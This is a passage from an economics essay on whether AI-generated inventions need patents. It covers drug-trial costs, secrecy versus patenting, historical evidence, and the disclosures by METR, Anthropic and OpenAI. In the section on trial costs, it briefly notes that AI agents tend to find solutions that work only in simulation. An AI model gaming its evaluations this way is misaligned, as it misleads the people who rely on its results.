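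| Chance of success (*p*) | 15% | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| Profit if it succeeds, with / without a patent (*V* / *v*) | 4,000 / 1,500 | 4,000 / 1,500 | 20 / 3 | 20 / 3 |
| Total cost (*c* + *D*) | 405 | 400.1 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Expected profit with a patent (*pV*) | 600 | 600 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected profit without one (*pv*) | 225 | 225 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Does the patent decide? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The drug earns $1.5 billion even without a patent, because some doctors stay with the original and the regulator keeps copies off the market for a few years. But the firm has only a 15 per cent chance of earning that, which isn't enough to justify spending $400 million on trials. Lowering the cost of the idea hardly helps, since it was only about 1 per cent of the total. The idea was most of the cost of the algorithm, so when an AI system cuts the cost of the idea from $2 million to $50,000, the firm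 goes ahead with or without a patent.

If *D* is larger than *pv*, the firm needs exclusive rights even when the idea is free. Otherwise, the patent stops mattering once the idea costs less than *pv* − *D*, which is $1 million for the algorithm.

Anything that raises *v* can take the place of a patent. If longer regulatory exclusivity lifted the drug's unpatented profit from $1.5 billion to about $2.7 billion, the firm would run the trials without a patent. A doubtful patent can also be enough. If the firm names a chemist as the inventor of a molecule that its AI agents designed, and thinks a court would uphold the patent with probability *q*, its expected profit is $225 million plus *q* times $375 million. It would run the trials for the expensive idea if *q* is at least 48 per cent. Uncertainty about inventorship may therefore make no difference to one drug and stop the trials of another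 that is only slightly less promising.

The rule leaves out some of what firms consider. They can abandon a drug after a bad early trial, so they rarely risk all of *D* at once. They also care about when the money arrives, so *V* and *v* have to be discounted to the present. And a firm with a limited budget may turn down a profitable project for a better one, so a patent may change which project it chooses without changing how much it spends.

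### Adding the cost of the machine

An investor also has to pay for the invention machine. Suppose one costs $100 million to build and finds only algorithms like the cheap one in the table. Without a patent, each algorithm has expected earnings of $1.5 million and costs $550,000, which leaves $950,000 towards the cost of the machine. With a patent, each leaves $9.45 million. The owner would expect to recover the cost of the machine after 106 algorithms without patents, or after 11 with them.

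Patents therefore determine whether anyone builds this machine only if its builder expects it to find between 11 and 105 algorithms worth developing. Abbott's argument that patents on the output encourage people to build inventive machines holds within that range. A less productive machine wouldn't be built even with patents, while a more productive one would be built without them, so patents on its output would be the kind of windfall de Rassenfosse warns about. The range is less exact in practice, because a builder has to guess how productive the machine will be, and 106 algorithms may compete with each other for the same customers.

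The return on a machine that finds only drugs like the one in the table depends much more on patents. Without them, none of its molecules is worth testing, so the machine earns nothing. With them, each molecule is expected to leave about $200 million after trial costs, so one good candidate pays for the machine. The cost of the trials therefore determines whether the machine is worth building, as well as whether its molecules are worth developing.

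In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), Cuntz, Fink and Stamm, economists at WIPO and the Swiss patent office, imagine that AI entirely replaces human inventors and that nobody can patent what it invents. They think innovation would not suffer if it consisted only of inventing, with no equipment to buy beforehand and nothing to develop afterwards. But they think total research costs are unlikely to fall far enough for firms to stop worrying about copying. They cite a study that found deep learning makes research more capital-intensive, with a larger share of the budget going on equipment. Spending on machines may therefore grow as the cost of each idea falls.

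Many firms will rent a general-purpose AI system instead of building their own. The rent is then part of *c*, and whether the system's owner recovers its investment depends on revenue from all its customers, most of whom may not be inventing anything.

### Evidence from cancer trials

Firms do not publish their estimates of *p*, *V* and *v*, so economists have to look for cases where some projects get more years of exclusive sales than others. Cancer research is one such case. A patent's term runs from filing, and drug companies file before they start trials, so a longer trial leaves fewer years to sell the drug without competition.

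Suppose the example drug's patent has ten years left when the drug goes on sale. The patent adds $2.5 billion to the drug's profit, or $250 million a year. If the trials took eight years longer, the patent would have only two years left and would add $500 million. The expected profit with a patent would fall from $600 million to $300 million, which is less than the trials cost, so the firm would not run them.

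Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for this effect in cancer drugs. A cancer trial usually has to show that patients live longer, so it takes more time when patients already survive for years. The paper gives the example of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A biotechnology firm funded a three-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread, while the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, funded an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread.

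One study matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records. The registry held nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10 per cent of whom survived for five years. It held about 6,000 trials for patients with localized cancer, about 70 per cent of whom survived that long, and fewer than 500 trials aimed at preventing cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials.

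Early cancers might have fewer trials because they offer scientists fewer promising ideas. Budish and colleagues tested this with leukaemias and lymphomas. For these cancers, the US drug regulator accepts blood counts and similar measures, called surrogate endpoints, as evidence that a drug works, so a trial can finish before researchers know how long patients live. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers, and among blood cancers longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. Blood cancers that kill quickly, for which surrogate endpoints save little time, had about as many trials as other deadly cancers, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to study. Based on this comparison, cutting a year from the time it takes to bring a drug to market would raise research investment by between 7 and 23 per cent.

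A government would also prefer a quick trial to a slow one, so the number of trials alone does not prove that private firms choose badly. But a survival rate ten percentage points higher went with 13 per cent fewer private trials, compared with 8.6 per cent fewer publicly funded ones. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. About half of all trials had no recorded sponsor, though this would bias the comparison only if the gaps were related to survival.

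It is unclear how much of this is due to patents, because managers who care too much about short-term profits would also avoid long trials, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Williams (2019) said in *What inventions are we missing?* that the estimates were directly relevant to surrogate endpoints and research subsidies but not to patents. The estimates do show that firms pass over valuable drugs when they have to wait too long for the profit.

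AI could make that wait longer if, as Tomašev and colleagues expect, machines produce ideas faster than the ideas can be tested. A firm whose agents design 200 molecules this year has to file before rivals' agents find the same ones, but it may be able to test only a few at a time. If the example drug waits five years for its trials, its patent has five years left at launch instead of ten, and the expected profit with a patent falls from $600 million to about $413 million. The trials cost $400 million, so almost any further delay would make them unprofitable. Starting the patent term when the drug goes on sale, which Budish, Roin and Williams consider as a remedy, would solve this. But it would let a firm hold on to thousands of untested molecules without using up any of their patent terms.

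### Drugs that companies abandon

Some molecules cannot be patented, usually because someone has already published them or because recent science makes them look obvious. They are the closest existing equivalent to molecules with no human inventor, since the trials cost as much and rivals are as free to copy the result.

Drug companies usually drop compounds they can't patent, according to *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* (Roin 2009), which draws on interviews with people in the industry and textbooks on medicinal chemistry. Companies check a compound's patentability at least three times before they test it in people. Scientists cross unpatentable compounds off the list at the start of a project, a patent attorney reviews the few that remain, and lawyers do a thorough search again shortly before clinical trials.

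The checks focused on American patents because the United States brought in about half of the industry's profits at the time. Companies would abandon a drug they could not patent there, even if they could protect it elsewhere. If they still work this way, a Swiss or German patent naming the person who ran the AI agents would not persuade them to develop a molecule that has no inventor under American law.

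An episode from the 1960s is even closer to the case of machine-made molecules. Drug companies used to screen compounds that scientists had made with funding from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. In 1962 a policy change made it hard for the companies to get effective patents on these compounds, and they stopped screening them. The standoff ended only after an investigation by the Comptroller General, Congress's chief auditor, forced the government to change the policy. The compounds were presumably cheap to obtain, as a machine's candidates would be, but the companies would not look for medical uses for them without the prospect of a patent.

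Roin could not count the drugs patients lost this way. Companies rarely announce what they have dropped, and most of the abandoned compounds would probably have failed in trials anyway. People in the drug industry also have an interest in saying they need patents, although their accounts matched those of academic researchers and venture capitalists.

A company that drops one molecule can usually test another, so total research may change little. Patients then lose only the difference in benefit between the abandoned drug and its replacement. AI could reduce that difference by suggesting dozens of similar molecules, some of which a chemist could modify and patent. The loss would be greater for a disease that only one or two molecules can treat.

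### Countries that strengthened drug patents

Comparing countries that introduced drug patents with countries that did not seems a more direct test. Qian (2007), in *Do National Patent Laws Stimulate Domestic Innovation in a Global Patenting Environment?*, matched 26 countries that introduced them between 1978 and 2002 with similar countries from a sample of 92. Patents alone did not increase innovation, whether measured by domestic research spending, drug exports or American patents weighted by later citations. Innovation did speed up in countries that were richer, better educated and economically freer. Beyond a certain level, strengthening patent protection seemed to reduce innovation.

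The TRIPS treaty on intellectual property provided another test, because it made countries adopt drug patents at different times. Rich countries had to comply by 1996, developing countries generally had until 2000, and the poorest now have until 2033. Kyle and McGahan (2011), in *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS*, counted the phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people, that companies started each year between 1990 and 2006 for 84 categories of disease. They estimated the potential market for each disease from the number of people it killed, counting deaths in countries with and without drug patents separately.

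Patents in rich countries were associated with more trials for the diseases common there. Patents in poorer countries were not followed by more trials for neglected diseases, such as malaria and tuberculosis, which mostly kill people in those countries. The study did not measure how hard each disease was to treat, and the death records for the poorest countries were incomplete. But the result fits the rule, because if patients cannot afford to pay much more than the cost of making a drug, *pV* stays below *D* and a patent changes nothing. Even if an AI system found a malaria drug for free, somebody would still have to pay for the trials.

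Studies like Qian's probably understate the effect of patents. According to Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review recent research, firms in a small country may already be developing products for the world market, so a new patent law at home adds little to their expected earnings. The same problem would affect a study of inventorship rules. If South Korea began to grant patents on machine-made inventions, its laboratories would still face the old rules in the United States and Europe, and their spending might hardly change. That result would not show how firms would respond to a change in American law.

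Budish, Roin and Williams reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found surprisingly little on how much research spending responds to patent length. They noted that economists had known the question mattered since William Nordhaus modelled the best length for a patent in the 1960s.

There is better evidence that drug companies respond to expected profit in general. Kyle and McGahan cite a study of the 1983 Orphan Drug Act, which gave drugs for rare diseases extra years of protection in the United States. Companies developed more of these drugs afterwards, although the act also offered tax credits for trials. When American policy required children to be vaccinated against six diseases, firms roughly doubled the number of candidate vaccines in trials. Another study found that a 1 per cent larger market was associated with about 4 per cent more new drugs. A patent also increases what a successful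 drug earns, although it does so by raising prices, so it should have a similar effect on research.

### How firms protect other inventions

Outside medicine, much of the evidence comes from surveys of how firms protect their inventions. In 1994 the economists Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed nearly 1,500 research laboratories in American manufacturing. On average, the laboratories said patents had effectively protected about 35 per cent of their new products, while secrecy and being first to market had each protected just over half. The figure for patents was about 50 per cent in the drug industry, but only about 23 per cent for new manufacturing processes across all industries.

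In 2023, Filippo Mezzanotti and Timothy Simcoe studied a nationally representative sample of American firms from 2008 to 2015. Firms considered patents less important than trade secrets, trademarks and copyrights. The small minority of firms that patented anything accounted for an overwhelming share of research spending. This doesn't show that they needed the patents, since large firms do most of the research and also have the lawyers to file. Cuntz and colleagues find that the differences between industries have changed little over the decades. Lead time tends to matter most in electronics, and patents in the life sciences.

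These answers suggest that *v* is close to *V* for many phone components and far below it for drugs, so the human-inventor rule may discourage few projects in electronics. The surveys don't settle this, because firms reported which kinds of protection worked, not which projects they would have dropped without a patent. A firm that relies on lead time for 95 of its 100 products may still need patents for the other five.

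All of these firms were competing against human engineers. Suppose a rival's AI agents can now study the delivery algorithm and build their own version within a week. The firm loses its lead, and the algorithm's profit without a patent falls from $3 million to $1 million. The firm's expected profit without a patent is then $500,000, slightly less than the $550,000 cost, so the patent matters again even though ideas have become cheaper.

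This may be the main weakness in the argument that patents on such inventions have become unnecessary. How much it matters depends on what rivals can see, because an algorithm that runs on a firm's own computers is much harder to copy than one inside a product that anyone can buy. AI may also make some lead times more valuable, if a firm can use a six-month lead to produce the next three versions.

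### Whether AI also makes development cheaper

The calculations so far assume that AI makes ideas cheaper but changes nothing else. If it also made trials cheaper or more likely to succeed, even drugs might not need patents. The example drug would no longer need a patent if its trials cost less than about $225 million instead of $400 million, or if its chance of success rose from 15 per cent to about 27 per cent.

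Some evidence suggests that drugs from AI-focused biotechnology companies have better odds of passing trials, at least early on. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, most of them at Boston Consulting Group, reviewed the molecules these companies had taken into trials. Between 80 and 90 per cent had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, compared with roughly half of drugs in general. About 40 per cent had passed phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work. That is close to the usual rate, and only a handful of molecules had got that far.

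Suppose AI raises the pass rate in phase 1 from 50 to 85 per cent and changes nothing afterwards. The example drug's overall chance of success would rise from 15 to about 25.5 per cent, and its expected profit without a patent would be about $383 million, just short of the $400 million needed. But passing phase 1 more often also means paying for the expensive later trials more often. That would raise the average cost, so the decision to invest would probably still depend on the patent.

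Results for individual drugs have been mixed. In Insilico Medicine's 12-week phase 2a trial for lung fibrosis, which had 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment failed to beat a placebo in a mid-stage trial in 2023. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in phase 3, the large final trials. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug is debatable, because its designers relied heavily on physics simulations. These results show that software can help to find drugs that work in patients, but a few trials cannot show whether it has changed a drug's chance of success.

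General-purpose models have also begun to design proteins. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to five different targets. Specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. At that rate a laboratory needs to test about nine designs to find one that binds, which makes candidates cheap. But binding is only an early requirement for a protein drug, which must also be safe, last long enough in the body and improve patients' health. The results do not show whether GPT-6.2's designs would do any of these.

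Trials will probably remain expensive, for several reasons. A new drug usually has to improve on existing treatments, which keep getting better. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI may lead to more personalised drugs, each suitable for fewer people, which would make it harder to find enough volunteers for a convincing trial. Software can help with recruitment, but they doubt it can overcome problems such as distrust of medical research or distance from a trial site. Computer simulations can screen out bad drug candidates, but they are too crude to replace experiments, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that work only in the simulation.

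Changing what trials have to measure may be the more promising way to cut development costs. If AI systems found an early sign in the blood or in scans that reliably predicted survival in breast or prostate cancer, trials could be years shorter, as they already are for leukaemia. Researchers would first need long trials to show that the sign predicted survival, and regulators would have to accept it. But the estimate of 7 to 23 per cent more investment for each year saved suggests that shorter trials could matter more to cancer research than any plausible change in the cost of finding molecules.

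Patents would still matter for some drugs even if AI improved the odds of success. Take a molecule with the same costs and profits as the example drug but only an 8 per cent chance of success. Even with a patent, its expected profit of $320 million wouldn't cover the cost of testing, so no company would test it. If AI raised its chance to 15 per cent, a company would test it only with a patent. Improvements of this size could increase the number of drugs that depend on patents. Roin found that the non-obviousness test tends to exclude the drugs that looked most likely to work from the start, so these improvements could also make those patents harder to get.

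For inventions that a computer can check, such as the delivery algorithm, both *c* and *D* should keep falling as AI agents get better at writing and testing software. The case for a patent will then depend almost entirely on how easily rivals can copy the result.

### Spending on AI without these patents

Companies have been building AI capacity rapidly while purely machine-made inventions remain unpatentable in most countries. Cuntz and colleagues report that worldwide corporate investment in AI grew from about $13 billion in 2015 to $92 billion in 2022. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined capital spend of up to $740 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. Tom's Hardware put the total for the same four companies at about $410 billion in 2025.

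The figures weaken one version of Abbott's argument, because they show that companies will pay for very expensive general-purpose AI without any assurance that they can patent what it invents. But these companies expect to earn most of their money from cloud computing, advertising, subscriptions and software, so their spending is weak evidence that investors would pay for a specialised robotic laboratory, which has no such income, without the prospect of patents.

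The companies' customers also have more protection than the law appears to give them, because they can often get a patent by naming an employee as the inventor. Investors may reasonably expect most valuable inventions to get patents for now, so the present boom does not test how much they would invest without patents. We also cannot observe how much companies would have spent under a different rule.

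Most importantly, the companies are spending the $740 billion on chips, buildings and electricity, while patents seem to matter most at the trial stage. The same money would pay for 1,850 sets of trials like the example drug's. The spending figures do not capture drug companies that refuse to test machine-made molecules because they cannot get patents. If those molecules go untested, more data centres will only add to the list of molecules waiting for trials.

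## Whether refusing patents would lead to more secrecy

A firm that cannot patent its AI agents' findings can still use them in secret. Tomašev and colleagues worry that rich firms would do this. *AI-Generated Inventions* predicts that without patents many machine-made inventions would stay secret, including some that are ready to sell. Other researchers would then lose the published descriptions. How much that matters depends on how many inventions firms can hide and how much people learn from patents.

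### What a firm can hide

A firm cannot sell a drug or a hinge and keep it secret, so a ban on patents would not lead to more secrecy about such products. A firm would either sell the product and accept copies, or never develop it. Secrecy can replace patents only for things that customers never receive, such as a factory process or software that runs on the firm's own servers.

| Invention | What a rival can learn from the product | What the firm can do without a patent |
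|---|---|---|
| Drug | Its full structure | Rely on regulatory exclusivity, or drop it |
| Hinge in a folding phone | How it works | Sell it and profit from a short lead |
| Can coating | Most of the ingredients, less about how the factory applies them | Keep the process secret |
| Battery material | What it is made of, but often not how to make it | Keep the process secret |
| Delivery algorithm on the firm's server | Only the routes it chooses | Keep all of it secret |
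| Method of training an AI model | Very little | Keep all of it secret |

A firm with a new battery material might patent the material and hide the furnace settings that produce it. If the law barred the patent because a machine had designed the material, the firm could still keep the settings secret.

Companies can still keep drugs secret before they go on sale. Suppose a company's agents design 200 molecules that it cannot patent. It has no reason to publish the list, and doing so would create prior art against any version that its chemists might modify later. The molecules would stay in the company's files, untested.

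A ban on patents also adds no secrecy where firms would have chosen secrecy anyway. *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser 2003) reports that in the 1994 survey of American laboratories, secrecy was the most widely used form of protection in 17 of 33 industries, and patents in only two. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 inventions and firms could keep 400 of them secret. If firms would patent 100 of those 400 when the law allowed it, refusing patents would move at most 100 inventions into secrecy.

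### When a secret is worth more than a patent

In a model by Moser, an inventor chooses between protection that is certain but ends on a fixed date and protection that could last forever but might fail in any year. The choice is easy to adapt to inventions whose human inventorship is doubtful. Let *d* be the share of its profit that an invention keeps from one year to the next, *s* the chance that a secret survives another year, and *q* the chance that a court would uphold a 20-year patent. If the firm earns nothing once the secret is out or if the patent fails, secrecy is the better choice when

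1 / (1 − *ds*) > *q* × (1 − *d*²⁰) / (1 − *d*).

When the profit from a process falls by a tenth each year and a secret has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, the firm should apply for a patent only if it thinks the patent has at least a 41 per cent chance of holding up. If AI systems make copying easier and the secret's yearly chance of survival falls to 50 per cent, a 21 per cent chance is enough. A product that anyone can copy on sight cannot be kept secret, so the firm should file even if the patent has only a 12 per cent chance. This helps to explain why a drug company would name a chemist as the inventor of a molecule that its AI agents designed.

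The answer changes when ideas go out of date quickly. If the process loses half its profit every year, the firm should file only if it has at least an 83 per cent chance of a valid patent, or 67 per cent when copying is easy. Doubts about inventorship therefore matter most for inventions that a firm can hide for a while and that will be worth little in a few years.

### Countries that had no patents

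In the nineteenth century some European countries had no patent system. Moser traced their inventions through the catalogues of two world fairs, in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876, which list both patented and unpatented inventions. National committees chose exhibits for novelty and usefulness and rejected more than two thirds of applicants. Her main comparison covers about 18,000 exhibits from northern Europe. Switzerland had no patent law at either date, Denmark had only a rudimentary one, and the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869.

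Countries without patents still produced many inventions, but in a different mix of fields. Switzerland, which had no patents, sent 110 exhibits per million people to London, second only to Belgium with 117. In 1851, scientific instruments, a category that included watches, made up 28 per cent of exhibits from countries without patents and 8 per cent of those from elsewhere. In 1876, food processing made up about a quarter of exhibits from countries without patents and nearly 16 per cent of those from elsewhere.

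Inventors in these two industries made little use of patents even where they could get them. Fewer than 10 per cent of British exhibits in either industry mentioned a patent, compared with almost 39 per cent in manufacturing machinery. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser, 2012) reports that British exhibitors across all industries had not patented 89 per cent of what they showed in 1851.

Some of the secrets lasted a long time. Twelve experts tried and failed to reconstruct the watch springs of a Swiss inventor named Lutz. From 1823 to 1840, watchmakers in the Vallée de Joux kept an agreement to take no apprentices. In 1871 two Dutch firms, Jurgens and Van den Bergh, began making margarine by a method its French inventor had explained to them because he thought his French patent protected him. Van den Bergh later found a better recipe and kept it secret. Jurgens analysed the product and sought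 information from its rival's workers, but still could not copy it in 1905.

The evidence comes from three small countries, which could also copy foreign inventions freely. Switzerland's many watchmakers may reflect a long tradition rather than the lack of patents. The Dutch evidence is more useful because it follows one country over time. Food processing rose from 11 per cent of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to 36 per cent in 1876. But food processing's share also rose in countries with patents, from about 4 to 16 per cent, so perhaps half of the Dutch increase would have happened anyway.

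If the pattern holds, a ban on patents for AI-generated inventions would change which research firms give to AI. A chemical company could use its agents to improve its factory processes, which it can keep secret, and leave new products to its chemists, who can still be named as inventors. The company might spend as much on research as before, but other researchers would see less of it.

### Inventions that the government kept secret

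Unlike the Swiss watchmakers, who chose secrecy, some American inventors had it imposed on them by their government during the Second World War. The patent office ordered applicants to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, about one in 25 of those it received, and stopped examining their applications. The inventions included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945, the office lifted almost all the orders at once, so an invention from 1941 might have been secret for four years, and one from the spring of 1945 for a few months.

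Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to measure how secrecy affected later research. He compared how often later patents cited secret patents and others from the same field and year. Among firms that had no government research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The gap appeared in patents that other inventors filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed researchers in building on these inventions by a few years, after which they caught up.

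Government contractors showed no such effect. They could ask permission to share secret inventions, particularly with military suppliers, which may be the reason.

The secrecy worked. Gross traced words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents through other patents and books. Words from secret patents were no more common than words from other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. Secret inventions also stayed off the market. Gross looked for 572 chemical terms in the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical company. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

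These orders were harsher than trade secrecy, since a firm that keeps its process secret can still sell what the process makes. The Du Pont result is therefore weak evidence of how trade secrecy affects products. The orders' effect on later research is better evidence, because in both cases other inventors cannot read about the invention. That effect may even understate the damage from trade secrecy, since none of these orders lasted much more than five years, while Van den Bergh kept its recipe secret for decades.

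The same study comes closest to testing how firms behave when they cannot count on patents. Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. The patent records do not show whether these firms had turned to trade secrets or had stopped inventing. Gross thinks it more likely that they invented less, because he would expect large firms to have reacted most if firms had only changed how they protected their work. A ban on patents might therefore lead a small firm to drop a line of research that a large one would continue in secret.

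### Publishing sooner

Three further studies measure what happened when people could read patents sooner or more easily. Until 2000, an American application stayed secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Congress then required publication 18 months after filing, for applications filed from 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate that the change would harm inventors.

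Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a "twin" at the European Patent Office. Europe had always published applications after 18 months, so the twins show what would have happened to the same inventions without the new American law requiring publication on that schedule. Over ten years, citations to the American patents rose by 14.7 per cent relative to their twins. The time before other inventors first cited them fell by more than a quarter. Firms whose patents had faced the longest delays also increased their research spending, by about 4 per cent for each 16 months of earlier publication.

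Earlier publication also seems to have reduced duplicated work. Very similar patents became rarer, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, Hegde and Luo's study, found that biomedical licensing deals happened about 10 months sooner.

American publication had a large effect even though the European twin was already public. Hegde and colleagues attribute this to inventors looking mostly at patents from their own country. In support, they found a larger effect when they used Japanese twins, which few American inventors could read. AI systems can now translate a Japanese patent in seconds, so publishing the same invention in a second country probably adds less than it did in 2000. Publishing an invention that would otherwise appear nowhere should still have a large effect, but the study does not measure that, because every invention in it was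 public somewhere.

Before the internet, inventors outside Washington had to travel to read a full set of patents. In 1975 only 20 American libraries held one, and by 1997 every state had at least one. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared areas around the new patent libraries with areas around libraries in the same state that held other government documents. In its preferred estimate, patenting within 15 miles of a new patent library rose by 18 per cent, or about 3.2 patents a year for every 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles.

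Libraries had to apply to join, so a librarian who expected a local boom might have applied just before it. But patenting had been similar in the two groups of areas beforehand. The extra patents also mostly used technical words new to the area, which suggests that inventors were learning from what they read. Patent law did not vary between areas, so the study separates the benefit of reading patents from the burden of obeying them. That is useful here because refusing patents would remove both.

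### How much patents teach

Critics doubt that patents teach much. Chien, in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure*, complains that the average patent is full of legalese and vague language. Applicants have good reason to reveal as little as the patent office will accept. Some engineers avoid reading patents because a firm that knowingly infringes one may have to pay more in damages. Roin wrote in 2005 that patent disclosures play "an insignificant role in promoting R&D spillovers". If he is right, firms could stop disclosing inventions in patents with little loss to the public.

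The legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette replied that the benefits are larger than most people think. As Gross notes, she found that inventors in some fields, such as nanotechnology, do use patents as background knowledge. In *Patents, what are they good for?*, Resende Ferreira, Ricetto and colleagues (2022) surveyed 421 Brazilian chemistry researchers and found that only 43 per cent consulted patents, but 92 per cent of those who did thought them relevant to their work. Many criticised the technical detail.

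The evidence from patent libraries supports this. The libraries' effect was strongest in chemistry, where a patent has to identify a substance precisely. So the critics are probably right about much of software and electronics but wrong about chemistry. Secrecy would hurt other researchers most when the hidden invention is a chemical process.

Better AI weakens some of the critics' points. An AI system can read through tedious legalese, and it can compare one vague patent with a thousand related ones to work out what the applicant probably did. But better AI also makes a published idea worth less. If any packaging company can get the can coating from its own AI system for $500, reading the published recipe saves it only $500.

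Even a rival with an excellent AI system would save three years if it could read which of 200 battery materials failed after three years of use. Patents rarely contain such test results, since an applicant has to explain how to make the invention that works but need not list the attempts that failed. Tomašev and colleagues discuss markets in scientific data where failed experiments would have a price. As ideas become easier to produce, what firms do with their test results may matter more to other researchers than whether they apply for patents.

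### Copying and rediscovery by machine

Secrecy has become less reliable before, in the nineteenth-century chemical industry. In the middle of the century, chemists often could not tell how a rival had made a product. Later advances, including the publication of the periodic table, made it easier to find out, and Moser (2012) shows that inventors in the industry then moved towards patents. Her study covers more than 8,000 British and American inventions at fairs between 1851 and 1915, so the shift took place over decades.

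AI could have a similar effect on many industries at once. Today, Jurgens could use chemical analysis to list what was in Van den Bergh's margarine, have an AI system suggest processes that could produce that mixture, and have a robotic laboratory try them. A machine can test thousands of guesses about a watch spring, while twelve experts can test only a few. Nobody seems to have measured how much faster this makes copying. AI should help most where a rival can buy the product and least where the rival can see only the output of a server.

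Chemical firms in the 1870s and later could turn to patents when secrecy stopped working. Under the human-inventor rule, a firm could not patent a process conceived by a machine, at least if it was honest about the process's origin. If secrecy failed, the firm would have neither kind of protection, so the likely result is less research on such processes rather than more secrecy.

A rival may also find the invention without copying anything. If four competitors use similar AI systems, and each has a 30 per cent chance of finding the coating in a given year, the chance that all four miss it is only about 24 per cent. A competitor's chemist might also modify the machine's recipe enough to count as its inventor and then patent it. American law gives a limited defence to firms that had already used an invention commercially for at least a year, but a newer user could be sued over its own process.

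That risk gives firms a reason to publish, since prior art blocks later patents. A packaging company that does not expect its secret to last might describe the coating on its website to make sure it can keep using it. Refusing patents could therefore increase disclosure of some inventions, particularly cheap ones that many firms are likely to find.

In a field that moves as fast as AI research, rivals would learn less from published patent applications, even if every machine-made invention could get a patent. A firm that discovers a better way to train its AI models can use it the same day, and the improved models may find the next improvement within weeks, so the first discovery might be out of date before anyone copied it. By the time the patent office published an application after 18 months, a method that loses half its value every year would have about a third of it left. Applicants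 can ask for earlier publication, but fewer than 1 per cent do, according to Hegde and colleagues.

### Advice to keep secrets, and what firms do

Nixon Peabody advises clients to consider secrecy when no human inventor is apparent. Legal advice like this is meant to help clients avoid a bad outcome in court, and it is not evidence that they have stopped filing patent applications.

No published study appears to show firms choosing secrecy because they doubted that a human had made the invention. This is unsurprising because firms do not usually announce inventions they keep secret, and the current American guidance dates only from November 2025. A firm can also more easily name an employee as the inventor.

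Changes in behaviour might show up first among applicants who ask the office not to publish. An American applicant who gives up patents abroad can keep an application secret until the office grants it, and half of the applications filed in 2005 took more than 38 months. A firm with doubts about inventorship could wait to see how courts rule and, if the rulings are unfavourable, withdraw the application and keep the invention secret. If firms with automated laboratories began asking for this much more often than other firms, it would suggest that the rule was driving them towards secrecy. A fall in their applications would be harder to interpret, as it was for the wartime firms.

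### The METR redactions and the OpenAI manuscripts

In late 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withheld research evidence for a reason that had little to do with patents. It had given internal data to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, which published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could speed up other developers.

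Anthropic may have made the redactions to protect its lead, to avoid hastening a technology it considers dangerous, or both. The offer of a patent would probably not have changed its decision. To patent a research method, Anthropic would have had to publish it, and it could then rarely have proved that a rival was using it, because rivals train their models on their own private computers. The human-inventor rule reduces disclosure of such methods very little, since firms would hide them under any patent law. METR's access did more for disclosure, because its staff saw evidence that outsiders normally don't see and the public got their conclusion.

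A month earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had been much more open, posting 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

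Patent law generally does not cover mathematical results as such, so OpenAI had no prospect of patenting the ones it published. But it gave up little by publishing them, because few people would pay for a secret theorem and the manuscripts were good publicity for the model that wrote them, which OpenAI kept to itself. The episode shows that a firm may publish freely when it has nothing to gain from hiding a result, but not that OpenAI would publish a cheaper way to make a battery material, which would be worth a lot of money to a firm that alone knew it.

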